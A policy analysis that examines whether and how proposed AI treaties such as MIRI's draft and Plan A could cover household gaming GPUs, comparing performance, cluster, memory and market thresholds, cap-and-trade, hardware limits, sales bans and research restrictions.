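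Another objection, from the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that Plan A would let governments read nearly everything people ask AI systems, because almost all of the systems would run in monitored data centers. One of Plan A's authors answered that surveillance would probably be worse under the alternatives, and that the plan would still work even if it allowed far more private use. The exchange wasn't about household cards, but collecting them would strengthen the objection, since people could no longer avoid the monitoring by running a model at home.

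One supporter of strict controls, who helped write MIRI's draft treaty, said in an online discussion that having to ban the most powerful consumer GPUs would be "not so bad", whereas banning consumer laptops would be very costly or impossible. The author also expected the treaty to cover the desktop GPUs that Nvidia markets for AI, many of which are within a factor of three of data center chips on most measures. These views were tentative, and the author wanted a technical body to decide exactly what counts as an AI chip.

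The estimates above partly support this. Buying the 6 million RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s would cost about $22 billion, which is little compared with the cost of the accelerators. It would affect 3 percent of card owners, and the rest could keep playing on the cards they have. But enforcing a ban on owning the top models would still require finding the cards that people kept, which a ban on selling new ones would not.

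## Thresholds that would exempt households

Exempting ordinary owners would remove most of the difficulties of collecting household cards. Lawmakers could set a threshold for the speed of a single chip, the combined speed of a group of chips, or the amount or type of memory. They could also base the exemption on the market the manufacturer intended the chip for. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think an international system for controlling AI chips could probably exempt consumer GPUs. They accept that some people would still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, but doubt this would stop the system from governing the most powerful models.

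### Speed per chip

US export rules restrict chips according to their Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) simplified the limits in 2023, a gaming card has been covered if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Data center chips can be covered at a lower TPP if they have a high performance density, meaning a high TPP for their size.

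*A Growing Yard*, an analysis by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that BIS calculates TPP from the highest speed a chip can theoretically reach. For a gaming card, that is the higher of its two ratings, the one with 16-bit sums. TPP therefore overstates how useful gaming cards are for training, relative to accelerators, by a factor of about two.

The table ranks some Nvidia chips by TPP, calculated from the company's specifications.

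| Chip | Made for | TPP | Trillion FLOP/s, 32-bit sums | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | Gaming | 1,975 | 62 | 12 GB GDDR |
| H20 | Data centers | 2,368 | 148 | 96 GB HBM |
| A100 | Data centers | 4,992 | 312 | 40 or 80 GB HBM |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 165 | 24 GB GDDR |
| L40S | Data centers | about 5,800 | 362 | 48 GB GDDR |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | 210 | 32 GB GDDR |
| H100 | Data centers | 15,824 | 989 | 80 GB HBM |

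No limit on total processing performance (TPP) separates gaming GPUs from data center AI chips. A limit low enough to include the A100 would also include the RTX 4090 and 5090. A limit of 10,000 would exempt every gaming card and include the H100, but it would miss the A100. Measuring speed with 32-bit accumulation works better, because a limit of 250 trillion FLOP/s would include the A100 and L40S but exempt the RTX 5090. The H20 would still fall below that limit, although its large, fast memory makes it much more useful for AI than its speed suggests.

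Limits written for another purpose can be badly wrong for a retirement program. BIS (2026) reviews exports to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Every chip in the table meets both conditions, so a program that borrowed these limits would exempt every one, including the H100.

A per-chip limit can also cover hardware unintentionally. CSET checked more than 900 AI chip products against the export rules. It found that three Tachyum server processors and a Tesla chip might need a full license, and that 13 Intel server processors appeared to need at least a notification. BIS probably had not meant to control such general-purpose processors. They exceeded the limits because designers had added units for multiplying matrices.

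Manufacturers also design chips to fit just under a limit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* gives the RTX 5090D's TPP as 4,750, 1 percent below the export limit. The card would exceed that limit if its owner ran it slightly faster than its advertised speed. Before the launch, a forum user claimed that the card locked itself when someone tried this, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*.

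Such redesigns would defeat the purpose of a limit on accelerators, but they might be welcome for gaming cards. TrendForce reports that the RTX 5090D ran games as well as the RTX 5090, even though Nvidia had cut the 5090D's AI rating by 29 percent. A limit on new gaming cards could reduce their usefulness for training with little effect on gaming, as long as buyers couldn't undo the change.

### When ordinary cards reach a fixed limit

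A limit that affects only the most expensive gaming cards today will eventually affect ordinary ones. How soon depends on how fast gaming cards improve, which has varied a lot. TPP rose 27 percent from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, or about 11 percent a year. From the RTX 3090 in 2020 to the RTX 5090 in 2025, it nearly tripled, or about 28 percent a year, because the RTX 4090 was more than twice as fast as the card it replaced.

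The table applies both growth rates to four cards that Nvidia launched in 2025. The earlier date assumes the faster rate. New generations come out only about every two years, so the actual dates would depend on when they launch.

| Successors to the | TPP in 2025 | Reach the export limit of 4,800 | Reach one H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 | 1,227 | 2030–2038 | 2035–2050 |
| RTX 5070 | 1,975 | 2028–2033 | 2033–2045 |
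| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | by late 2027 | 2031–2039 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | already above | 2028–2033 |

The RTX 5070 was among the most common cards on Steam in 2026. If its successors pass 4,800 between 2028 and 2033, a program using that limit would start to cover ordinary gamers then. A limit of one H100-equivalent would exempt them for longer, although the top gaming card could reach it as early as 2028.

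Lawmakers could raise the limit as gaming cards improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, recommends a mechanism for updating limits on training compute, which it treats as a filter for deciding what deserves a closer look. Applying that advice to chips would conflict with the purpose of a retirement program. If the danger depends on the absolute amount of unsupervised computing power, a faster card is more dangerous even when everyone owns one. Each time lawmakers raised the limit to keep gamers out of the program, they would accept more risk.

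### The intended market

The export rules also consider the market a chip is meant for. Under BIS's *Part 740*, exporters can't use the notification procedure for the most powerful chips "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter". According to BIS guidance, exporters must submit a data sheet or similar document to show which market a chip is for.

A market test would exempt every gaming card, however fast, and would never need updating. But manufacturers decide how to describe their products, so a company that could no longer sell accelerators after a retirement program would have good reason to offer something very similar as a gaming card. The test is also unclear about professional cards such as the RTX PRO 6000, and it wouldn't stop buyers from putting gaming cards in data centers, as some Chinese companies did.

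IAPS still advised BIS to keep the distinction for now. It found that chip designers can work around almost any precise technical definition, and it knew of no proposal that would hold up. In the long run, it wanted a technical test to replace the market test, and it urged manufacturers to distinguish their consumer GPUs more clearly from their data center products. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, also uses the export criteria for lack of a better definition. It warns that if people could pool gaming GPUs effectively, verifying an agreement would become much harder, and that preventing such pooling could seriously harm privacy.

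The problem that worried IAPS is much smaller for a retirement program, which mainly deals with existing chips that nobody can redesign. Officials could publish a list of the models they want, as Australia published a price list for its gun buyback. CSET's review of 900 products suggests that such a list would be long but manageable. It could include the A100 and leave out the RTX 4090, which is rated faster, without a general rule to justify the difference. Lawmakers would need a general rule only for new chips and for cards that workshops have rebuilt.

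### The speed of a whole cluster

Scher and colleagues apply their threshold to groups of chips rather than individual chips. Their definition of an AI chip includes GPUs and may extend to repurposed hardware, so gaming cards could easily qualify. But governments have to declare and monitor only "covered chip clusters", which are sets of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s.

The draft adds up the total processing performance (TPP) of the individual chips and sets the limit at 253,184. A household would need 38 RTX 5090s or 48 RTX 4090s to exceed it. If TPP were measured with 32-bit accumulation, it would need 76 RTX 5090s or 96 RTX 4090s.

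Scher and colleagues set the cluster limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s partly to match their limits on training. On the assumptions given earlier, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring limit of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. People could therefore use undeclared chips to exceed the monitoring limit, but using them to break the ban would be impractical. A set of 37 RTX 5090s, just under the cluster limit, would take about twice as long, because the RTX 5090's TPP overstates its training speed. A single RTX 5090 would take a year and a half to reach even 10²² FLOP.

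The limit is also meant to leave hobbyists alone. Few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and nobody would exceed the limit by keeping a few old game consoles. The cost argument is somewhat weaker for gaming cards, since 38 RTX 5090s, enough to reach the limit, cost about $180,000 at August 2026 prices. But those cards would draw about 22 kilowatts at full power, roughly 18 times what an average American household uses, and hardly anyone has that many at home.

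Enforcement was another reason not to set the limit lower. Scher and colleagues expect that officials could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult. By their account, a limit of 16 is already hard to enforce, and one low enough to include gaming PCs would be far harder.

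*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is more confident about low limits. It finds that smaller numbers of chips are easier to acquire outside an agreement, but that tracking chips from the factory onward doesn't fail at any particular cluster size. That method relies on TSMC's dominance in the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators need. Gaming cards don't use this packaging, so tracking it would miss them.

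### Whether 16 is the right number

One commenter on the draft thought a limit of 16 H100s was much too low. He calculated that 16 H100s would take about 2,000 years to match the largest training runs, which used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, he suggested a limit of about 64 H100s, which would take 50 years to match them even if better algorithms made training ten times as efficient. Another commenter added that the largest models wouldn't fit in the memory of 16 H100s.

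A reply defending the draft pointed out that the two sides disagreed mainly about how much training is dangerous. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1/500 of the figure in the objection. The reply also noted that developers can now train with 8-bit numbers. At 8-bit speed, 64 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, so the higher limit would not fit the rest of the draft. The allowance for better algorithms is also small. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, training would become ten times as efficient in a little over two years.

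A limit of 16 may be too high. An earlier version of the definition, *Article II* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that 16 is twice the number the book calls clearly safe. Scher and colleagues say they might have to lower the limit to 8. They would also ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP, an amount 16 H100s can reach in about ten weeks. The cluster limit therefore gives much less protection against someone who improves a published model than against someone who trains a new one.

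The dispute over whether the limit should be 8 or 64 hardly matters for households, because an owner would need 19 RTX 5090s to exceed the lower limit and 152 to exceed the higher one. The choice affects small businesses much more.

### Which cards count together

A cluster limit works only if the law defines which chips belong to the same cluster. Scher and colleagues count chips together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their computers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

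The last condition covers pooled runs. Each home would be exempt, but the cards working together would count as one cluster. The pooled run of 200,000 average cards described earlier would be at least 400 times the limit. The organizer couldn't declare the cluster, because the draft requires covered clusters to be in monitored facilities. Any pooled run large enough to matter would therefore be illegal, although people could still legally own the cards.

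The wording covers more than AI training. Volunteers' graphics cards in Folding@home perform workloads together, so the project could count as a covered cluster even though it only simulates proteins. The bandwidth condition may also be too broad. A single home connection rarely reaches 25 gigabits per second, but Scher and colleagues add up the bandwidth of all the connections between computers, and about 420 typical home upload connections would reach the threshold.

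The location condition is a problem for people who live or play games close together. Scher and colleagues give three H100 servers in the same building as an example of a covered cluster, and they don't require the chips to have the same owner. Read literally, the condition would cover an apartment building whose residents had 129 RTX 5070s between them, or a large gaming event where people bring their own computers. This is surely not the intention, and a final text could avoid it by counting only chips that one person or organization controls.

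### Sales of loose cards

Someone could still build a covered cluster from chips bought one at a time. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues propose that governments make a "reasonable effort" to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent. They decided against registering every such chip and sale, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once officials have listed those in clusters.

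It is unclear whether the threshold of one H100-equivalent applies to each chip or to the whole sale. If it applies to each chip, no gaming card qualifies, and a dealer could sell any number of RTX 5090s without reaching it. If it applies to the sale, an order for three RTX 5090s is enough. That reading would help officials find people assembling clusters, and few gamers buy three top cards at once. The expectation that few loose chips will remain is reasonable for H100s but not for desktop gaming cards, about 200 million of which are already loose.

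The draft's rules on new chips could affect gamers much more than its cluster limit would. The draft requires officials to track all newly produced AI chips until someone installs them in a declared cluster, with no exemption for small numbers. It also requires two weeks' notice before any planned transfer of AI chips. If gaming cards counted as AI chips, shops could no longer sell them for home use, and even transferring a used card might require approval.

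Scher and colleagues probably don't intend this. They expect inspectors to recognize current AI chips by their large amounts of HBM, among other features, and they leave the exact definition to an annex. The definition there would determine whether people could keep buying gaming cards, regardless of the cluster limit negotiators chose.

### Memory type and size

Memory type separates gaming cards from accelerators better than speed does. In the table of Nvidia chips, a rule based on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would exempt all the gaming cards and miss only one data center chip, the L40S. It would include the H20, which is slow but useful. The rule would also cover a few chips that are not accelerators. AMD sold some gaming cards with HBM until 2019, including the Radeon VII, and CSET notes that Intel has made server processors with HBM.

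Export officials already use HBM as a warning sign. Companies that manufacture chips for others must look more closely at a design that has both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The RTX 5090's chip has 92 billion transistors but no HBM, so it doesn't trigger the check. The risk is that designers would build accelerators with GDDR to avoid an HBM rule. The memory would be slower, but designers already accept that in the L40S.

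A limit on memory size is easier to get around. A program that collected every card with more than 32 GB would take the RTX PRO 6000 and exempt all standard gaming cards. But workshops already add memory to gaming cards, so a card that was exempt when sold might later exceed the limit.

MIRI's draft now limits a cluster's memory as well as its speed. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the change, announced in April, responds to a finding that someone could combine data center chips in clusters that were each too small to declare. The new limit is 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s.

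MIRI describes this limit in two ways, which would affect gaming cards differently. Its explanation refers to "high-bandwidth memory" (HBM), so gaming cards with GDDR would add nothing to the total, and only their speed would count. The definition refers to "accelerator memory", which would include GDDR if gaming cards count as AI chips. The second wording presumably applies, since Scher and colleagues use it in the draft.

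The table shows how many cards it takes to exceed each limit.

| Limit | RTX 4090s | RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| Export limit, TPP of 4,800 per chip | 1 | 1 |
| One H100-equivalent per chip | never | never |
| 16 H100-equivalents, by TPP | 48 | 38 |
| 16 H100-equivalents, with 32-bit sums | 96 | 76 |
| 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | 54 | 41 |
| 1,280 GB of HBM | never | never |
| Made for data centers | never | never |

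The memory limit changes little for these two models, because a growing collection would exceed the TPP limit first. It matters more for cheaper cards, which have a lot of memory for their speed. It takes 311 RTX 3060s to exceed the TPP limit, but only 107 to exceed the memory limit of 1,280 GB. The memory limit also covers smaller groups of cards rebuilt with more memory, such as 27 RTX 4090s with 48 GB each, which are more likely to be used for AI.

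Apple's computers are a difficult case because their GPUs share the main memory. Apple has sold a desktop Mac with 512 GB of memory. If all of it counted as accelerator memory, someone with three of these Macs would own a covered cluster. They cost about $9,500 each at launch, so this could affect a few enthusiasts who run large models at home.

### How different owners would fare

The next table applies the limits to four typical collections. The third column uses the export limit, and the fourth and fifth use the two limits in MIRI's draft.

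| Owner | Cards | TPP of 4,800 per chip | 16 H100-equivalents | 1,280 GB of accelerator memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer | 1 RTX 5090 | Covered | Exempt (0.4) | Exempt (32 GB) |
| Hobbyist who runs AI models | 4 RTX 5090s | Covered | Exempt (1.7) | Exempt (128 GB) |
| Internet café | 120 RTX 3060s | Exempt | Exempt (6.2) | Covered (1,440 GB) |
| Render farm | 200 RTX 4090s | Covered | Covered (67) | Covered (4,800 GB) |

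A limit based on HBM or on the intended market would exempt all four.

The export limit gives the oddest results, because it covers the gamer with one fast card but exempts the café, whose cards together have more than 14 times as much computing power. The cluster limits exempt both the gamer and the hobbyist by a wide margin.

The café would be covered only because of its memory. Replacing its cards with RTX 5070s would give it 15 H100-equivalents, still just under the limit on speed, and leave its total memory unchanged. Scher and colleagues suggest moving smaller collections of chips to a data center for remote use. This might suit a company that rents out computing power, but a café's customers use its computers in person. Negotiators could exempt cafés by adopting the HBM wording, but this would also exempt a warehouse with the same 120 cards.

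A render farm, which produces images for films and advertising, is harder to exempt. Its cards are in racks with good cooling and a fast network, so the operator could switch from rendering to training without buying anything. Under the draft, the farm could keep rendering if inspectors could check what the cards were doing. A retirement program without such inspections would have to take the cards or accept the risk that they would be used for training.

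### A limit that has to shrink

As algorithms improve, any limit on computing power could eventually cover households. Scher and colleagues warn that if methods keep improving threefold a year, the size of the clusters that officials must monitor has to fall just as fast. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. Measured by TPP, a single RTX 5090 would exceed the limit after about three years and four months, an RTX 5070 after less than four and a half years, and an RTX 3060 after a little over five.

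The draft would let the head of its technical body lower the cluster limit immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. The United States and China would then have to approve the change for it to last. Scher and colleagues hope that restrictions on research will make such reductions unnecessary. If those restrictions failed, negotiators would have to either extend the limit to gaming PCs or leave it unchanged as the training it allowed became more dangerous.

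## Controls that leave cards in homes

Governments that left gaming cards in homes could still limit how many new ones manufacturers sell, what those cards can do, and how quickly training methods improve. Limits on sales and design would mainly affect new cards, so the 200 million desktop cards already in use would remain available for training until they wore out.

### Plan A's trigger

The AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* describes Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* points out that the plan assumes the most dangerous progress depends on large data centers and scarce high-end chips. In the plan, consumer hardware matters mainly as a future risk.

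Under the plan described in Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, governments would consider new controls if production of consumer hardware seemed on track to roughly double. They could then introduce cap-and-trade, have manufacturers redesign their chips so that nobody can train AI on them, or do both. The trigger is based on the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of today's phones and computers. With twice as many devices in the world, the same number would be only 2.5 to 5 percent, and an organizer could more easily enlist them unnoticed.

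The trigger is less suitable for a retirement program, which must guard against a fixed level of danger that existing gaming cards may already be able to reach. Changes in production also take time to affect the number of cards in use. Manufacturers now ship between 1.4 and 2.9 million H100-equivalents of desktop gaming cards a year. At twice that rate, with cards lasting five years, the stock would eventually reach 14 to 29 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 6.5 million today.

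### Cap-and-trade

In a cap-and-trade scheme, a government decides how much of something companies may produce, issues permits for that amount, and lets companies trade them. The European Union uses this method to limit carbon dioxide from power plants and factories.

Plan A would also apply it to AI computing power in general. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast interview about the plan, report that it would limit growth to one doubling a year and use the proceeds to pay for a citizens' dividend. Governments would therefore have to sell at least some of the permits.

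For gaming cards, each permit could cover one trillion FLOP/s, measured in 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia would need 210 permits to sell an RTX 5090 and 30 to sell an RTX 4060. At $2 each, permits would add $420 to the cost of an RTX 5090 and $60 to the cost of an RTX 4060. A cap on the number of cards would be simpler, but manufacturers could respond by making each card faster.

Alexander also describes the measure as a tax, which would work differently from a cap in the economic boom that Plan A's designers have in mind. A tax sets the extra cost but doesn't limit how many cards people buy, so those who had become much richer might just pay it. Under a cap, the amount of computing power is fixed, and the permit price rises until demand falls to that level.

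If governments adopted both of Plan A's measures, ordinary chips would need permits, while manufacturers could sell unlimited numbers of redesigned ones. A high permit price would give companies a reason to develop the redesigned chips. Its only effect on cards already sold would be to raise their resale value, which could persuade owners to repair cards they would otherwise throw away.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a scheme with a different purpose, which is to reward efficiency. It argues that the industry's reliance on scale shuts out academics and smaller companies and harms the environment. Rewarding efficiency could conflict with a retirement program, because a method that trains the same model with less computation would also help someone organizing a pooled training run.

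### Whether a card can run games but not train AI

Alexander thinks governments would probably turn to redesigned chips, which would make taxes and limits on consumer hardware unnecessary. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that graphics and AI both consist of linear algebra, mostly additions and multiplications, and that a chip that couldn't do this arithmetic would hardly be a chip.

The objection has grown stronger since games began using neural networks to generate pixels. Removing the Tensor Cores would greatly slow training, but players would also lose DLSS.

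Some proposals would allow chips to run models but not train them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, includes "inference-only" hardware in a summary of possible controls, along with tracking consumer computer sales. But the backward pass of training uses the same kind of matrix multiplication as the forward pass, so the arithmetic alone doesn't distinguish them. Inference-only cards could also generate answers for reinforcement learning, the part of training that suits home computers best.

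A redesign could still succeed if it made training impractically slow. Nvidia already slows training on gaming cards to some extent. The L40S and the RTX 4090 use the same chip design, but the L40S is more than twice as fast with 32-bit sums. It has about a tenth more Tensor Cores, which explains only a small part of the gap. Nvidia has halved the rate for 32-bit sums on gaming cards since it first gave them Tensor Cores in 2018, and nobody appears to have removed the restriction. This hardly affects games, because the neural networks that draw pixels work well enough with less precise sums. Cutting the rate further would have less effect, because programmers could do more of the work in 16-bit sums.

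### Limits on memory and connections

Another answer to the objection is to limit a card's memory and its connections to other chips without limiting its arithmetic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls fast communication between accelerators a useful point for enforcement because it is a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems.

A memory limit would mainly affect racked clusters. If no new gaming card had more than 12 GB, a cluster would need 94 cards instead of 35 RTX 5090s to hold a 70-billion-parameter model during training. Manufacturers would also have to make the cards reject extra memory, or workshops would add it. The limit would not change the earlier estimates for pooled runs, which already assume 12 GB, and most cards in homes have that much or less. Lowering the limit to 8 GB would raise the number of cards needed to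 hold a 500-billion-parameter model from 333 to 500. That would make a pooled run harder but would not prevent it, and many recent games would run badly.

Manufacturers could restrict the data a gaming card sends to the computer without restricting the data it receives. A game sends a lot of data into the card, but little has to return because the finished picture leaves through the monitor cable. During AI training, a card must keep sending results to other cards, which the restriction would limit. Many gaming laptops would need an exception because they send the picture back through the main processor.

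Suppose new cards could send only 100 MB per second. In the earlier example of 40 racked cards training a 70-billion-parameter model, each card sends 67 MB after about 0.14 seconds of arithmetic. The transfer would take 0.67 seconds, nearly five times as long as the arithmetic, so the cards would spend most of their time waiting.

The same limit of 100 MB per second would not affect a pooled run, because it is about 13 times the typical household upload speed. The compression that Pluralis developed for slow home connections would also help a racked cluster. Compressing the 67 MB transfer by a factor of 100 would cut its time to less than 0.01 seconds. Limits on memory and connections would therefore make ordinary training methods much slower in racks but do little to stop methods designed for the internet.

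### Nvidia's mining limit

Nvidia has already tried to slow gaming cards at one task without affecting games. In February 2021, it launched the RTX 3060 with a limit that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum. The card's software and firmware were designed to recognize the mining calculation and slow it down. Graphics cards were scarce, and Nvidia wanted more of them to reach gamers, so it also began selling separate cards for miners. In May it announced the same limit for newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards. Cards already sold kept their full speed, and the RTX 3090 never received the limit.

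Nvidia reported that by that summer, more than 80 percent of the current-generation gaming cards it shipped had the limit. Used cards without it often sold for more, so the limit made cards less attractive to miners. Card prices fell in the summer of 2021 but rose again in the autumn, and stayed well above Nvidia's list prices. The limit's effect on gamers is harder to see because cryptocurrency prices also changed sharply in those months and China cracked down on mining. Miners bought few of the separate mining cards once the initial demand had passed. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from them fell from $266 million in mid-2021 to $24 million by the following January.

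Nvidia's limit on mining speed lasted a little over a year. Miners regained part of the lost speed within months and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum stopped rewarding miners that September, which removed most of the demand Nvidia had tried to restrict.

A limit on training would be harder to design than the limit on Ethereum mining, because miners all ran one fixed calculation, while developers can write a training program in many ways and change it when a card slows it down. Governments could also try to defeat the limit, and a retirement program would need it to last for decades. The restriction on 32-bit sums has lasted much longer than the mining limit, which suggests that manufacturers should restrict a general capability in the hardware rather than try to recognize a particular program.

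Halving the cards' speed would not be enough. If a training run needed 54,000 average cards to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, a limit that worked perfectly would raise the number to 108,000, still a tiny share of 200 million cards. The limit would also have to apply to every manufacturer. AMD didn't limit mining on its cards, and one commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave this as a reason for buying them.

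### Changing cards after sale

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on controls for AI accelerators, distinguishes between hardware built into a chip, hardware added afterward, and firmware or software changes. Only new gaming cards could have built-in hardware controls. Adding hardware to existing cards would require officials or technicians to handle each one, which would be almost as difficult as collecting them.

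Firmware and software updates can reach cards in homes. Nvidia could release a driver that blocks large training programs, and game companies could require it for new games. Many gamers would install it without noticing. But someone who wanted to train AI could keep the old driver, use a computer without an internet connection, or write other software.

Sony's experience with the PlayStation 3 shows the likely result. Until 2010, owners could install Linux on the console, and researchers had linked many consoles into cheap supercomputers. Sony then removed the option in an update. Owners who refused the update kept Linux but lost access to Sony's online service. The researchers didn't need that service, so they could keep using the consoles they had. Sony later settled a class action brought by American customers.

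Some supporters of stronger controls would allow expensive chips to run only software with an approved digital signature. One suggested applying this to AI chips that cost more than $1,000, and argued that it would hardly affect daily life because phones and game consoles already work this way. The price limit would exempt the RTX 5070, so most of the computing power in new gaming cards would remain unrestricted. Phone and console makers chose their own restrictions, and people who dislike them can still buy an ordinary PC. A legal requirement for every powerful card would remove that choice. Someone would also have to decide which programs to approve, including those that scientists and game developers write for themselves.

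### Waiting for cards to wear out

If manufacturers stopped selling high-end cards, the number in homes would gradually fall. If cards last five years on average, about 20 percent go out of use each year, and if they last ten years, about 10 percent do. The table applies both rates to the earlier estimates of 6 million RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s and 6.5 million H100-equivalents in total. The first figure in each range assumes a five-year life, except in the third column, where it assumes a ten-year life because shorter lives mean faster replacement and a higher total.

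| Years after sales stop | RTX 4090s and 5090s left | H100-equivalents if only high-end sales stop | H100-equivalents if all gaming sales stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 million | 6.5 million | 6.5 million |
| 5 | 2.0–3.5 million | 8.8–10.2 million | 2.1–3.8 million |
| 10 | 0.6–2.1 million | 10.1–11.5 million | 0.7–2.3 million |
| 15 | 0.2–1.2 million | 10.9–11.9 million | 0.2–1.3 million |

The third column rises because it assumes that owners of ordinary cards replace them with something like an RTX 5070, which is faster than most cards now in use. Even if new cards never improved beyond that level, the total would grow by more than half within ten years. Stopping high-end sales would therefore limit projects that need the most powerful cards but not the total computing power in homes.

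Stopping all sales of gaming GPUs would be much more effective. After five years, it would remove between 41 and 67 percent of the computing power, which is within the range of estimated compliance with Australia's gun buyback. Officials wouldn't have to search any homes, but gamers would have no new cards to buy and manufacturers would lose that business.

The last cards would take decades to disappear. A cluster as fast as 10,000 H100s needs about 47,000 RTX 5090s. With an average life of five years, the 6 million high-end cards would fall to that number in 22 years. With an average life of ten, it would take 46 years. Owners would probably look after their cards better if they couldn't replace them, and a card that someone has stopped using may still work, so someone assembling a cluster could buy it.

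A sales ban announced in advance could also increase the stock at first, as buyers rushed to get the remaining cards. Chinese buyers did this with the RTX 4090 before the United States restricted its export.

### Restricting research

Governments could also try to stop people from finding better ways to use the cards they have. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet remaining far behind the largest models. MIRI's draft treaty would address this by restricting research on decentralized training and on training methods designed for consumer hardware. The treaty's technical body would classify each kind of research as controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or banned. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

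Such restrictions would affect old and new cards alike, because a better method increases what every card can do. They could also delay the most worrying pooled runs. If they slowed improvement in methods from threefold a year to threefold every two years, it would be about nine years, instead of four and a half, before a run with 10 million cards could match today's frontier.

But governments can't withdraw published methods, such as DiLoCo and techniques for dividing a model among homes. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) argues that the decentralized race has already begun and cites the runs by Pluralis and Covenant AI. The article exaggerates the size of the Pluralis run, claiming thousands of GPUs when only 330 contributed machines took part. But it is right that the basic methods work and that others can copy them. A ban would have to work by preventing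 the further improvements needed to run them on hundreds of thousands of home computers.

How well a ban would work depends partly on who makes those improvements. Google's experiments with DiLoCo and Pluralis's training run both took far more hardware than a hobbyist has. Governments can find organizations doing work on that scale, particularly companies that recruit participants in public. If most progress needs such experiments, cutting off the companies' funding could slow it greatly. A lone researcher with a few gaming cards could still work on compression or design a better small model, and stopping someone from sharing the idea would be very hard.

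The history of nuclear research partly supports both sides. American law restricts information about nuclear weapons, and governments have kept much of it secret for decades, but researchers can openly publish basic work on lasers that might one day make uranium enrichment cheaper. A similar rule for AI might leave general computer science alone and restrict only work that directly improves large pooled runs. Even that would invite legal challenges in the United States. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the restriction violated the First Amendment.

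The rule would also affect research with other uses. Google developed its more robust version of DiLoCo to keep training going when chips in its own data centers fail. One of Plan A's authors objected in an online discussion that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

### Slowing or reversing progress in computing

Some people want to slow progress in computing, because faster chips make any fixed limit easier to exceed. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research on better AI chips and how to manufacture them. These restrictions could also slow improvements to gaming cards, since TSMC makes the chips in the RTX 5090 and the H100 with the same family of manufacturing processes.

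The need for this depends on how fast consumer hardware is improving. Alexander says the price of chips' computing power falls by about 30 percent a year, but Nvidia's top gaming cards have not followed that trend recently. At their launch prices, the RTX 4090 cost $9.68 per trillion FLOP/s and the RTX 5090 cost $9.54, a fall of just over 1 percent in more than two years. The RTX 5090 is faster, but its launch price was higher by nearly the same proportion.

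Daily AI News' *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* goes further and calls for closing much of the industry that makes advanced AI hardware. It says the most important suppliers are in the United States and allied countries, and argues that consumers would lose little except AI if hardware went back ten years. Gamers would lose more. The GTX 1080, one of the fastest gaming cards of 2016, performs about 9 trillion FLOP/s and has no Tensor Cores, so it could not run DLSS and would struggle with many new games.

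Selling only cards like the GTX 1080 would cut the total from 6.5 million H100-equivalents to about 1.8 million once they had replaced all 200 million of today's desktop cards. That would take many years, because owners of faster cards would have good reason to keep them. Limiting sales to even older cards would reduce the total more, but Daily AI News acknowledges that this would be harder.

Supporters of dismantling the chip supply chain think it would make any agreement last longer. One participant in a discussion of Plan A estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years if governments destroyed the most advanced factories and the machines that equip them. Plan A's designers are interested in related ideas, and *Additional research for Plan A* describes one version, which restricts computing power rather than algorithms, as easier to enforce than the original.

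In the same discussion, one of Plan A's authors warned that a hidden project with 100,000 GPUs would have a much greater advantage in a world without other advanced computers. If those GPUs were H100s, matching their rated speed would take about 470,000 RTX 5090s. That is nearly a quarter of the RTX 5090s estimated to be in use, so a government that seized its citizens' gaming cards might gain a similar advantage.

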